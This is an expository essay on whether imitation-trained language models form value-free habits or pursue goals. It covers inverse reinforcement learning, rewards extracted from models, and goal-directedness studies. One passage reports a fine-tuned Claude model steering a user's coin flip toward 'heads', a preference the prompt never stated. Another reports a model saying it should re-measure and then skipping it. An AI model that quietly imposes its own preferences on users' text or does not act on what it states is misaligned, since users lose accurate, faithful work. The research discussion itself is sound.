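Pretraining raises a problem that robot demonstrations mostly avoid, because many of the tokens in a document describe outcomes, whereas every target in behavior cloning is an action. If a story says a boy touched a hot stove and burned his hand, the update raises the probability of both "touched", which is an action, and "burned", which is its outcome.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this deliberately in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* to train language models to operate websites and software tools. At each step of an expert's demonstration, their agent tries several actions that the expert did not take. The model learns to predict the result of each one, such as the error message after someone enters an invalid date on a flight-booking page. This training uses the ordinary next-token loss and no reward. They then train the model on the expert's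 own actions. In eight environments, the two stages together worked better than copying the experts alone.

The model in that experiment learned which actions lead to which outcomes, which is the knowledge that goal-directed action requires. It did so from data on the agent's own actions, without reward, a setup that sounds even more like habit learning than pretraining does. Training on the same error term can therefore produce either a habit or knowledge about consequences, depending on what the next token describes. Sutton told Patel that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will give it in response. That is true of the model's side of a conversation but not of much of the text it trained on, which seems the best reason to think that "habit learning" describes behavior cloning more completely than it describes pretraining.

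### Situations that never repeat

The 2019 model stores its habit strengths in a table, with separate entries for each situation. Updating a neural network changes weights that it also uses in many other situations, so a habit learned in one situation spreads to others that the network treats as similar.

The table does not work for language models because the exact text so far, unless it is very short, has usually occurred only once in the training data. The table would then give probability 1 to whatever followed it. A language model has to combine what followed in many similar passages. Repetition still strengthens the model's tendencies, but it is repetition of a kind of situation rather than of the exact text.

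This is probably the least damaging of the differences, because real animals don't use a table either. The sounds in the mouse experiment were random clouds of tones, so the mice had to treat many slightly different sounds alike. Their generalization had limits, though. When the experimenters replaced one familiar sound with white noise, the mice made more mistakes and the dopamine signal for the action grew, as expected if the new sound no longer predicted the movement.

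### Training a model on its own successes

One common kind of fine-tuning adds two of the things that pretraining lacks. The model attempts a task many times, a checker selects the successful attempts, and the model then trains on those with the usual next-token objective. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work of this type, in which language models wrote out reasoning for correct answers and then trained on it.

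Without the checker, training would not favor the method that works. Suppose a model tries method A in 30% of its attempts at a puzzle and method B in the rest. If training copies every attempt, the average error for A is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3, which is zero, so the policy may drift by chance but has no consistent direction. Action prediction errors alone fail in the mouse task for the same reason. If A always works, B never does, and training copies only the successes, the average error for A over all attempts is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, and A becomes more common with each round.

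This is closer to the animal model than pretraining is. The model learns from its own actions, an evaluator influences which ones it copies, and the copying step itself uses no reward. The model can also repeat the cycle, so that what it has copied affects what it tries next.

The rat's value-based controller still differs from the checker in timing. The controller influences the choice before the rat acts, and the habit system then copies the action even if it fails. The checker acts after the attempt and discards failures. If method A stopped working, training on successes would no longer strengthen it, whereas a rat's habit would keep growing with every press. Copying only the successes is also, on average, the same as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The machine-learning method that most resembles an animal's habit system is therefore a simple form of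 reinforcement learning, in which the reward determines which examples are copied but isn't part of the error.

### Pretraining with a judge

"Pretraining" is a stage in building a model, and it no longer implies a particular training signal. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) add rewards to pretraining in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. Their method splits documents into pieces of 128 tokens. For each piece, a stronger model scores the original human text, a rewritten version and several continuations by the model in training. Early on, the model's continuations are poor, so training relies on the original and rewritten text. Later, some of its continuations start to score higher than either.

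They tried two ways of using the scores. The first trains the model to copy only the highest-scoring version. If that is the human text, the step is ordinary pretraining on a passage, and if it is one of the model's continuations, the step is training on a selected output. The second raises the probability of the best version relative to the worst. It can therefore make something the model has just written less likely because the judge gave it a low score, whereas a value-free habit rule never weakens an action for turning out badly.

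Tan and colleagues used a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When they continued training an existing model in this way, factuality improved by 36% and safety by 18.5% relative to standard pretraining. Such a model has learned from evaluations of its own behavior before any fine-tuning, so the argument from the gradient does not apply to it, even though it might still seem natural to call it a "base model".

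Human judgments of quality also affect conventional pretraining, but less directly. One of the study's datasets, SlimPajama, is a version of a larger collection with more of the unsafe and low-quality text removed. This filtering happens before training and changes which documents the model copies, but the update treats every remaining token alike.

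## The view that copying a purposeful actor stores value

The cloning update contains no reward, but a record of someone's actions may still carry information about reward. A driver who brakes at most amber lights presumably does so because braking tends to turn out better. Some researchers argue that a policy copying the driver closely enough also copies how much better braking is. It would then store values even though it never received a reward.

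### From values to scores and back

The argument needs an assumption about how the driver chooses, usually that the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's value and T is a constant called the temperature. The driver almost always takes the best action when the temperature is low and chooses almost at random when it is high.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, derive this rule from a trade-off between value and variety. Suppose the driver picks the probabilities that maximize

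sum of π(action) × Q(action) − T × sum of π(action) × log π(action)

The first sum is the average value of the driver's choices. The second part is T times their entropy, a measure of how varied they are. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, the maximum comes where a small increase in any of them would change the total by the same amount:

Q(action) − T × log π(action) − T = the same constant for every action

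Rearranging gives log π(action) = Q(action)/T minus a constant, which is the softmax rule with Q/T as the scores.

A cloned policy also turns scores into probabilities with a softmax. If it copies the driver perfectly, the two sets of probabilities are equal, so

score of action = Q(action)/T + c

where c is the same for every action in a given situation. A neural network's scores before the softmax are called logits, so on this account a perfect clone's logits are the driver's values, divided by the temperature and shifted by a constant. If the driver brakes 80% of the time, the logit for braking is higher by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. At a temperature of 1, braking is worth 1.39 more to the driver than driving through, and at a temperature of 2 it is worth 2.77 more.

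Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a given policy, reversing the usual task of finding a good policy for a given reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to a question Kalman asked about control systems in 1964, and economists took up similar questions in the 1970s.

Q covers all future reward, so one more step is needed to get the reward for a single action. Let V be the overall value of a situation, which under the softmax rule is T × log(sum of exp(Q/T)). Then

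reward = Q(action) − V(next situation)

The formula is especially simple for text, because the next situation is always the text so far plus the chosen token. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that text generation fits the standard description of a decision problem, except that the reward is missing and has to come from data.

### Rewards extracted from language models

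In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to language models and concluded that any language model is the optimal value function for some reward. They tested it on models trained with direct preference optimization, a method that raises the probability of answers people preferred relative to answers they rejected. One 2.8-billion-parameter model had learned to summarize Reddit posts. When the researchers changed a job offer in a summary from $38,000 to $250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one, they could identify the altered words from the reward they extracted from the model. Keeping five candidates at each step instead of one, to find higher-probability summaries, raised the model's win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. With more candidates, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell.

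Those models had learned from human preferences, so it's no great surprise that they contained information about them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, made the bolder claim that next-token prediction alone puts a general-purpose reward model inside every language model. They proved that the logits solve a standard inverse reinforcement learning problem, and extracted what they call the endogenous reward with the formula above. When they added it up over a whole answer, the intermediate values canceled:

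total reward = T × log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. So when the method compares two answers, the one with the higher probability under the model ranks higher.

On RM-Bench, a test in which a reward model has to pick the better of two answers, the endogenous reward was right 70.2% of the time, against 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on preference data. It did very well on safety (91.2%) and chat (84.7%), but only a little better than chance on math (56.7%) and code (53.2%), where the trained models also struggled. However, the model in this test was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been trained to follow instructions after pretraining, so its score is weak evidence about what pretraining alone stores.

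The reward also changed with the prompt, so the logits don't contain one fixed set of values. On academic questions, it picked the preferred answer 76.9% of the time with instructions suited to academic writing, but only 30.4% of the time with instructions suited to entertainment.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier added a penalty to the usual training objective. The penalty ties the log-probability of each token to the difference in value between one situation and the next. With its weight at zero, the method is ordinary cloning. In tests on models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters, the new objective did as well as cloning or better and produced more varied outputs.

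They also checked whether the extracted rewards tracked the quality of the models' outputs. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean the reward ranked the outputs exactly as the quality measure did.

| Task | Quality measure | Inverse reinforcement learning | Ordinary cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts | Word overlap with a reference (ROUGE-1) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| English-to-German translation | Overlap with a reference (BLEU) | 0.43 | −0.05 |
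| Math word problems | Correct final answer, with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The right-hand column poses a problem for the claim that copying is enough. The rewards became informative only when the method used the added penalty and some of the model's own outputs, which helped it learn to distinguish those outputs from human text.

Part of the reason is probably that the cloning errors for all the actions in a situation add up to zero, so cloning never trains the constant c. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the policy unchanged, but V, which is meant to measure how good a situation is, depends on that constant. Copying can teach a network that one token is better than another at the same point, but copying alone doesn't determine whether the text so far is going well.

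### Fine-tuning as reward learning

Li, Vu and colleagues make the same case for supervised fine-tuning. They take an objective from inverse reinforcement learning that adds up Q(action) − V(next situation) along the demonstration and subtracts the value of the starting point. Each step ends in the situation where the next one begins, so V(next situation) can be counted with the next step instead. The value of the starting point goes with the first step, and the value after the last token is zero, so every step contributes Q(action) − V(current situation). At a temperature of 1 this equals log π(action), so the sum is exactly the score that ordinary fine-tuning maximizes. They conclude that fine-tuning learns a reward as well as a policy. The proof assumes that future reward counts as much as immediate reward and that only the demonstrations constrain which reward the method infers.

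They then used the recovered reward to train further. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 example answers and gave each one a reward for every token:

reward = log π(token) under the finished model − log π(token) under the half-trained model

Reinforcement learning on this reward produced answers that GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred to the fine-tuned model's in 55 to 67% of comparisons. Using the log-probability alone, which the theory also permits, lowered the rate to between 40 and 51%. Every log-probability is zero or negative, so a model can improve its total just by writing less. Subtracting the half-trained model's log-probability removes that bias. It also rewards the tokens that copying was still making more likely, so the extra training in effect keeps moving the model in the direction copying was already taking it.

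*Generalist Reward Models* and *Beyond Imitation* both reformulate copying as reward learning in a stronger sense than Wu and colleagues do. In Wu and colleagues' policy-gradient version, the reward only marked whether an output matched the record. In these two papers, the reward is supposed to explain why the demonstrator acted as they did, which it can do only if the demonstrator had a reason of the right kind.

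### Two demonstrators with the same record

Suppose Ana and Ben each fish at one of two lakes every day. Ana catches 2.2 kilograms more on average at lake A, and she follows the softmax rule with a temperature of 1, so she goes there 90% of the time. Ben doesn't care about fish. He picks his lake each morning by drawing one of ten slips from a hat, nine of them marked "A".

An engineer trains one policy on a long record of Ana's choices and another on a long record of Ben's. Both policies choose lake A over lake B with probability 0.9, so the logit for A is higher by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Using inverse reinforcement learning, the engineer infers that lake A is worth 2.2 more than lake B to each demonstrator. This is correct for Ana, who chose by value, but wrong for Ben, who did not, even though the two policies are the same. The engineer had to assume that Ana chose by value, since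 the logits contain no information about it.

Cal, a third demonstrator, goes to lake A out of pure habit, as in the 2019 model of Miller and colleagues. His habit strengths are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and a softmax turns them into choice probabilities after multiplying them by a scaling constant of 2.75. The gap between the scores is 2.75 × (0.9 − 0.1), again 2.2, so he also goes to A 90% of the time, and choosing A at that rate keeps his habit strengths unchanged. The derivation above also works for Cal if "habit strength" replaces "value", so a perfect copy of his value-free habit has the same logits as a perfect copy of a purposeful choice.

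Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split an actor into a reward and a planner that turns the reward into behavior. Any reward is compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner. One planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior, much as Ben's hat does. Another always picks the worst action, so the person's real preferences are the opposite of what they seem.

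Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out these odd ones, because the odd ones are among the simplest. "Do what this person does, for no reward" is hardly longer than a description of the behavior itself, whereas a realistic account of human goals and biases is long. Finding the sensible explanation requires assumptions about people that can't be learned from observing their behavior.

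People often assume that others are planning when they may be acting from habit. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, showed 264 adults a map on which someone took the shortest route home either two or eight times. A new shortcut then opened. A planner would take it, but someone acting from habit might not, even though both would have behaved the same way until then. Of the participants who had seen two trips, 94% predicted that the person would take the shortcut, as did 86% of those who had seen eight. The researchers thought participants were too ready to assume planning, since an earlier study suggests that after nine trips through a virtual maze most people miss half of the available shortcuts.

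For text, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states the assumption behind the endogenous reward, that the training data are near-optimal expert demonstrations. This is plausible for a set of worked solutions but much less plausible for the whole internet. If half of the internet's writers always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, a perfect copy gives A and B equal logits. The extracted reward is then the same for both, although none of the writers values them equally.

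*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the softmax assumption is robust to many kinds of error about the demonstrator, whereas the assumption that people always choose the best action is robust to none. But Ben differs from Ana by more than slight noise.

The best answer to the example is that real records cover more than one kind of day. Suppose a notice at the harbor showed each morning where the fish were. Ana's choices would follow the notice and Ben's would not, so their clones would differ. Text comes from people acting in a very wide range of circumstances, and it often includes their reasons. A large enough record could therefore give a copied policy something that tracks value across situations. This expectation is reasonable because the data are varied, but the identity between logits and values gives it no further support.

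### Many rewards for one behavior

Even if every demonstrator were like Ana, their behavior would not determine the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that one can assign any value to each situation and still find a reward that produces exactly the observed policy. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, a reward function has 30 numbers. The policy fixes only 20 of them, because the three action probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. The other 10 can take any value. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates this result, then uses least squares, a mathematical convention, to pick one of the possible rewards.

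Different rewards can explain the same behavior, and this matters for habits. Suppose a rat presses a lever and a pellet drops straight into its mouth. A reward of 1 for the pellet and 0 for the press explains the pressing, but so does a reward of 1 for the press and 0 for the pellet. If the lever then stops delivering pellets, pressing is worth nothing under the pellet reward and as much as before under the press reward. Inverse reinforcement learning can't determine from the original behavior which reward the rat has.

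Cao and colleagues make the same point about economics, where predicting what people will do after a policy changes requires knowing their actual reward, not just one that reproduces their past behavior. Observing the same person in sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting future reward, can determine the reward up to a constant, but only if the person chooses by the softmax rule. Li, Xu and colleagues say it's impossible to approximate the true reward even with complete knowledge of the expert's policy, so their guarantee covers only comparisons between two answers to the same prompt.

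### What an extracted reward is good for

Supporters can reply that an extracted reward can be useful even if it isn't the demonstrator's real one. Skalse and Abate (2024) say in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inferred preferences have to be right if the aim is to understand what someone wants, but need only help with the imitation if the aim is to imitate them well.

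Endogenous reward is useful for training. Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward, and its average score on five math benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. They also proved that such training can reduce how much a copied policy's small errors compound. Their bound on the loss from imperfect copying grows in proportion to the length of the answer, whereas the bound for plain copying grows with the square of the length.

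The improvement comes from favoring whatever was already likely. If training rewards a model with its own log-probabilities and keeps the entropy bonus at the original temperature, the best policy is the one it started with. Training changes the policy only if it drops or weakens the bonus, which shifts probability toward the actions that were already likely. Suppose we reward the policy that brakes at 80% of amber lights with log π and apply a KL penalty with a weight of 1. The best new policy is proportional to the square of the old one, so it brakes with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. With a weight of 0.01, the setting in the math experiment, the best policy would be proportional to the old one raised to the power of 101, and it would brake practically every time.

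*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this kind of gain as sharpening, which makes a near-optimal answer easier to sample. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) similarly finds that rewards based on a model's confidence make it more confident in what it already favored. Consistent with this, Li, Xu and colleagues show that extracting a reward from the improved model and training again yields no further improvement.

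Sharpening helps when the common answer is also the good one. Ana's clone would catch more fish if it went to lake A every day. Ben's clone would change in the same way without making Ben any better off. The gain in math is evidence that the people who wrote the training data mostly chose well, but the model can make that gain without evaluating anything. When the common answer is wrong, the reward is wrong too. If "visible from space" follows "The Great Wall of China is" more often than the correction does, the extracted reward is higher for the myth. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that a model could reward itself for false or harmful outputs that match its learned patterns.

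In *LC-ERD*, a successor method that tries to fix this, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that the endogenous reward measures how likely a step is, not whether it follows logically. They sample several attempts at each problem, keep those whose end result passes a check, and add a term that rewards staying close to what the successful attempts have in common. They report accuracy 8.5 to 14.2% higher than with standard endogenous rewards. The correction relies on the check on results, which copying didn't provide.

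### Described by values, containing them, using them

The dispute is easier to judge if one separates three claims that the phrase "the model has learned values" runs together.

The weakest claim is that values can *describe* the policy. Rafailov and colleagues showed that this is true of every softmax policy, which includes the clones of Ana, Ben and Cal. It can't count against the habit view, because values can describe a value-free habit too.

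A stronger claim is that the policy contains values, meaning that something inside it tracks how good an action or situation is, beyond how often people chose it. There is some evidence for this in language models. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on the internal states of general models such as Llama and Mistral do well at detecting reward signals. In experiments by Wulfmeier and colleagues, however, the rewards from ordinary cloning had almost no relation to quality. *Q-SFT* (2024) also describes value learning as very different from next-token prediction, and notes that engineers who want values from a language model typically add a new output with newly initialized weights. The policy may well contain the information, but apparently not in a form that can be read directly from the logits.

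The strongest claim is that the policy *uses* values to choose, and this claim matters most for whether a copied policy is a value-free habit. Finding values in a network with a classifier doesn't establish it, because a classifier can detect information that has no effect on what the network does. Testing it would require changing the internal value estimate, or making the outcome worthless, and checking whether the choice changes. None of the work on extracted rewards includes such a test.

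Even if a policy had absorbed Ana's values, it would hold them as they were when she made the record. If the fish in lake A died out, the policy would still go there 90% of the time unless it had also learned what those values depended on. Unlike a rat with a cached value, a clone whose training has ended learns nothing from trips that yield no fish. So if a copied policy fails to adjust when an outcome loses its worth, we can't tell from that failure whether it copied a habit or outdated values.

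## The view that a language model follows goals given in its context

A policy cloned only from Ana's good days at lake A will keep going there after the fish die out. If her record also includes earlier die-offs, when a notice went up at the harbor and she then went to lake B for a week, the clone can predict her well only by switching lakes after a notice.

In ordinary text, people often state a goal and then act on it. For example, someone writes that they have given up sugar and then turns down the cake. To predict such text well, a language model has to change its output when the text so far states a new goal, even though next-token training doesn't measure reward. Several researchers conclude that a language model can act on whatever goal its context describes.

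### Predicting people who have goals

Andreas (2022) claimed in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model predicting text sometimes infers roughly what the writer believes, wants and intends. The paper also claims that these inferences then shape what the model writes, much as a writer's own intentions would.

Andreas illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of facts (A), a third believed another set (B), and a third believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. Each article consisted of ten statements that its author believed. Andreas trained a small network to predict the next statement in 10,000 of these articles, without author labels.

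The statements so far are evidence of the author's type. If A and B are equally large and don't overlap, an opening statement from A rules out the B authors and makes an A author twice as likely as one who believes both. The next statement should then come from A with probability 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 83%. After five statements from A, that probability rises to 98%. Andreas could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth statement with 98% accuracy, which is about the best possible under those assumptions. When he set the internal state to its average for A articles, the network's output was like an A author's 89% of the time.

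He found similar evidence in earlier work on real text. A network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews had a single internal unit that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints.

Another experiment used questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong, such as whether the Great Wall is visible from space. Models answered about 38% of them truthfully with a generic prompt, 58% with a prompt describing a careful professor who wanted to answer truthfully, and below 20% with a prompt containing conspiracy theories. Neither the professor prompt nor the conspiracy prompt gave any facts about the test questions. A model that always gave the most common answer to each question would not have changed like this, although 42% of the answers were still wrong with the professor prompt.

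### Prompts as evidence

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as a predictive model of the world, not just of writers, because what people write depends on their surroundings. On this view, a prompt is evidence about a situation the model can't observe directly, and the model predicts what text would follow in the situations that best fit the prompt. For example, given text saying that Evan Hubinger is leaving the Bay Area, a model might infer that he is moving home to his family. If the model also has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer instead that he is leaving because of an earthquake.

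A stated goal is evidence of the same kind, so one model can write for someone selling a house or for someone trying to buy it cheaply. But the prompt is evidence only that certain words appear in a text. After "this food is poisoned", the likely continuation might be a refusal to eat or the punch line of a joke. Hubinger and colleagues think their description plausibly fits current models, but they also list alternatives, including "a loose collection of heuristics", which is closer to the habit view.

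Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the helpful assistant. They gave a base model a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants too. In the model's continuation, David wrote a lukewarm reference, which makes sense only given his goal.

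An assistant's goals may not all belong to the assistant character. In one test, a user's message told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user would flip a coin, then give it a dice problem if the coin came up heads or ask it to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Fine-tuning had apparently added a preference that the prompt didn't state, and this preference affected even the user's message, which the assistant was not supposed to be writing.

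### Asking for a result

The goal in the context can also be a number. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a model on recorded behavior in which each step was labeled with the total reward still to come. The model learned to predict the next action from that total and the earlier situations and actions. To use it, they entered the total they wanted, and the model produced actions that had been followed by such totals in the record. Without estimating any values, it matched or beat the leading model-free methods for learning from recorded data when tested on Atari games and other tasks.

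This works because a requested result picks out part of the record:

π(action | situation, result) ∝ π(action | situation) × P(result | situation, action)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is how often the demonstrator took the action, and the second is how often that action led to the result.

Suppose a driver goes home by the highway on 80 days and by a back road on 20. She gets home within half an hour on 10% of the highway days and 90% of the back-road days. An ordinary clone takes the back road with probability 0.2. Of the 26 quick trips, 8 were on the highway and 18 on the back road, so a model asked for a quick trip takes the back road with probability 18/26, or 0.69.

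The training error is the same as in ordinary cloning, except that the situation now includes the result. Cloning is called habit learning mainly because its training error doesn't include reward, but that doesn't prove the trained policy will ignore outcomes.

How often the driver took each road still affects the model's choice. If the driver had taken the highway on 98% of days, the model asked for a quick trip would take the back road only 16% of the time, even though the back road is nine times as likely to be quick. An agent that chose the road more likely to be quick would take the back road every time. A model asked for a result also copies actions that achieved it by luck. If a few lottery players got rich overnight and no office workers did, a model asked to get rich overnight would buy a ticket.

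The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names a different problem, trajectory stitching, as the central limitation of these models. Stitching means joining the good part of one recorded attempt to the good part of another. If one person walks from home to the bridge and another from the bridge to the market, a value learner can pass the market's value back to the bridge and then to home, but the sequence model has no example of a trip from home to the market.

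*DT-JEPA* (2026) reviews some later versions that take a demonstration of the task or a desired future state as part of the input. A future state is closer to what psychologists mean by an outcome, because it specifies what should happen and not only how much reward to collect.

### Rewards in the context

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that improves by trial and error while its weights stay fixed. The researchers first ran ordinary reinforcement learning on many separate tasks and saved each learner's whole history, from its first attempts to skilled behavior. They then trained a model to predict each action from the history before it, including the rewards. Because the recorded learners kept improving, the model had to predict that improvement to predict their actions well.

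One test was a gambling task with ten arms to pull. The odd-numbered arms were better 95% of the time during training, but the even-numbered arms were better in the test. Pulling odd arms out of habit would have worked badly, but the model adapted. A model trained only on expert behavior did poorly even when the odd arms were still better, presumably because experts who already know the best arm don't show how to find it.

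Researchers disagree about whether ordinary language models learn from rewards in this way. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) showed models their earlier answers, each with a numerical score, and asked them to try again. The models' answers improved as the list of scored answers grew, on tasks from number puzzles to competition mathematics. The researchers concluded that the models were doing reinforcement learning within the context.

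Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, repeated the procedure with false scores. On programming tasks and a simulated science course, one model improved almost as much when they reversed the scores, replaced them with random numbers or removed them. They also gave six models fixed sets of earlier attempts at programming problems. True scores beat both independent attempts and the two kinds of false score in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. In another 133, the earlier attempts helped, but true scores did no better than at least one kind of false score. This tally may understate the effect of scores because ties fell into the second group, and none of the six was a frontier model.

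They then measured how often a model reproduced one of its earlier programs.

| What the model saw | Copies of the lowest-scoring program | Copies of the highest-scoring program |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Earlier programs without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Earlier programs with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |

Seeing a program made the model more likely to repeat it, even if it was the worst one. True scores shifted the copying toward the better program, but Kwon and colleagues estimate that the effect of the score was only about 14% as large as the effect of seeing the program. So a language model can become more inclined to repeat itself within one context without any change to its weights, which resembles a value-free habit much more than reinforcement learning. This finding applies to bare numbers, and a sentence saying that the user now wants a shorter program may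 have a much stronger effect, since ordinary text contains far more examples of people responding to requests than of people improving from numerical rewards.

### Signs of planning in GPT-3

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 a choice task that psychologists use to distinguish planning from reliance on cached values. The model chose a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship reached the chosen planet 70% of the time and the other planet 30%. On arrival, the model traded with one of two aliens and received treasure or junk, with probabilities that changed slowly.

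The most informative flights are those that go to the wrong planet. Suppose the model chooses the ship that usually goes to X, but lands on Y and finds treasure. If it uses cached values, it will be more likely to choose the X ship again, because that choice led to treasure. If it uses its knowledge of the routes, it will be more likely to choose the Y ship, because that ship usually goes to Y. A value-free habit would favor the X ship just because the model chose it last time, whether it found treasure or junk.

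In 200 simulations of 20 rounds each, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice after finding treasure on the wrong planet, and more likely to after finding junk there. Planning predicts this pattern, and neither cached values nor simple repetition would produce it.

GPT-3 was less flexible in another task, in which it had seen three results from one option and one from the other. It strongly favored the option it had seen more often, even without good reason. Binz and Schulz attribute this partly to next-word training, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again. They also found that small wording changes could cause serious errors on familiar psychology problems, so GPT-3's result on one version of the spaceship task is limited evidence of a general ability to plan.

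### Measuring goal-directedness

Newer studies ask how well language models pursue a goal over many steps. A model may fail because it can't do the task or because it doesn't fully use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with this score:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

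Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, where random choices give an average of 15 cm and full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm. If the model's towers average 16 cm, its score is 0.5. The researchers estimated what a model could do by testing it separately on each part of the task, such as measuring a block with an inaccurate ruler.

In March and April 2025, a study tested eight models on four tasks with three to five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. One model wrote that it should probably measure again, but built its tower without doing so.

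In a further test, Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother", and its performance dropped. A goal-directed agent should do roughly this when the outcome loses its value. But the score measures effort toward a goal, not whether behavior changes when the goal does. They also tried counting measurements as a sign of persistence, but admit that this can't distinguish deliberate behavior from habit, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same output.

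Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to a contingency test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through mazes to a goal square with the whole map visible. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal in mazes 7 squares wide and 79% in mazes 15 squares wide. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

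They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. Some pickups may have been accidental, because stepping on the key's square collected it. In other mazes, however, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67% of runs, while an agent with no preference should have collected it in about half. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this copied association affected the model's choices even though it followed the stated goal most of the time.

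They also trained classifiers to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Many apparent lapses may therefore have come from errors in how the model represented the maze. But changing the internal activity at a single layer didn't reliably change the moves, and how the model uses this information remains unclear.

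All the models in these two studies were fine-tuned, so the results can't show how much goal-directed behavior comes from pretraining alone. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that a base model did some planning, though less effectively than after fine-tuning.

### When a prompt makes an outcome worthless

Suppose a user tells a language model that they have typed two pages and are about to close the program, and asks what to do first. The model recommends saving the document with probability 0.97. The user asks again in a new conversation, but adds that they were only testing the keyboard and don't want to keep the text. Now the model recommends saving with probability 0.04.

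The numbers are invented, but the steps match those of the rat experiment. The model has learned from many examples to recommend saving. The new sentence makes the outcome worthless, and the model gets no feedback before it answers. It stops recommending saving, so by the devaluation test the recommendation was not a habit. The user could test contingency degradation by saying instead that the program saves everything automatically, so that the text would survive whether or not they clicked "save".

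The example shows that the recommendation depends on what the user wants. It doesn't show that the model wants anything, because the kept document may be valuable only to the user.

### The longer cue

A defender of the habit view can reply that the two conversations present different situations. A rat that became ill elsewhere returns to the same lever in the same cage, but a language model's situation is the whole text so far, including the extra sentence. People who say they don't need a document usually close it without saving, so a model that copies them could learn one response to the text with that sentence and another to the text without it, without estimating what the document is worth. A rat could likewise learn to press a lever when a light is on and groom when it is off, and both could be habits.

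The same reply applies to GPT-3's choices in the spaceship task. A rule such as "after treasure on Y, take the ship that usually goes to Y" needs only the last result as its cue. In that case, it produces the same choices as planning without comparing expected rewards.

However, if a cue can be any length, the reply applies to every possible agent. Laskin and colleagues point out that one can view any agent's actions as a function of its history, however the agent works inside. The rat's nausea is part of its history, so a rat that stops pressing after becoming ill would also be responding to a longer cue, and no behavior would count as goal-directed.

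To predict anything, the habit theory has to limit how responses spread from old cues to new ones. The most natural limit is similarity: a response should be strong if it often followed similar situations in training. An experiment could refute this version of the theory. A prompt describes a machine with two levers, one that releases blue tokens and one that releases green tokens, and then says that blue tokens have become worthless. The experimenters invent new names for the levers and swap the colors at random, so past frequency favors neither lever. A model that relies only on similarity should choose at chance. To choose correctly every time, a model has to combine which lever releases which token with what each token is now worth.

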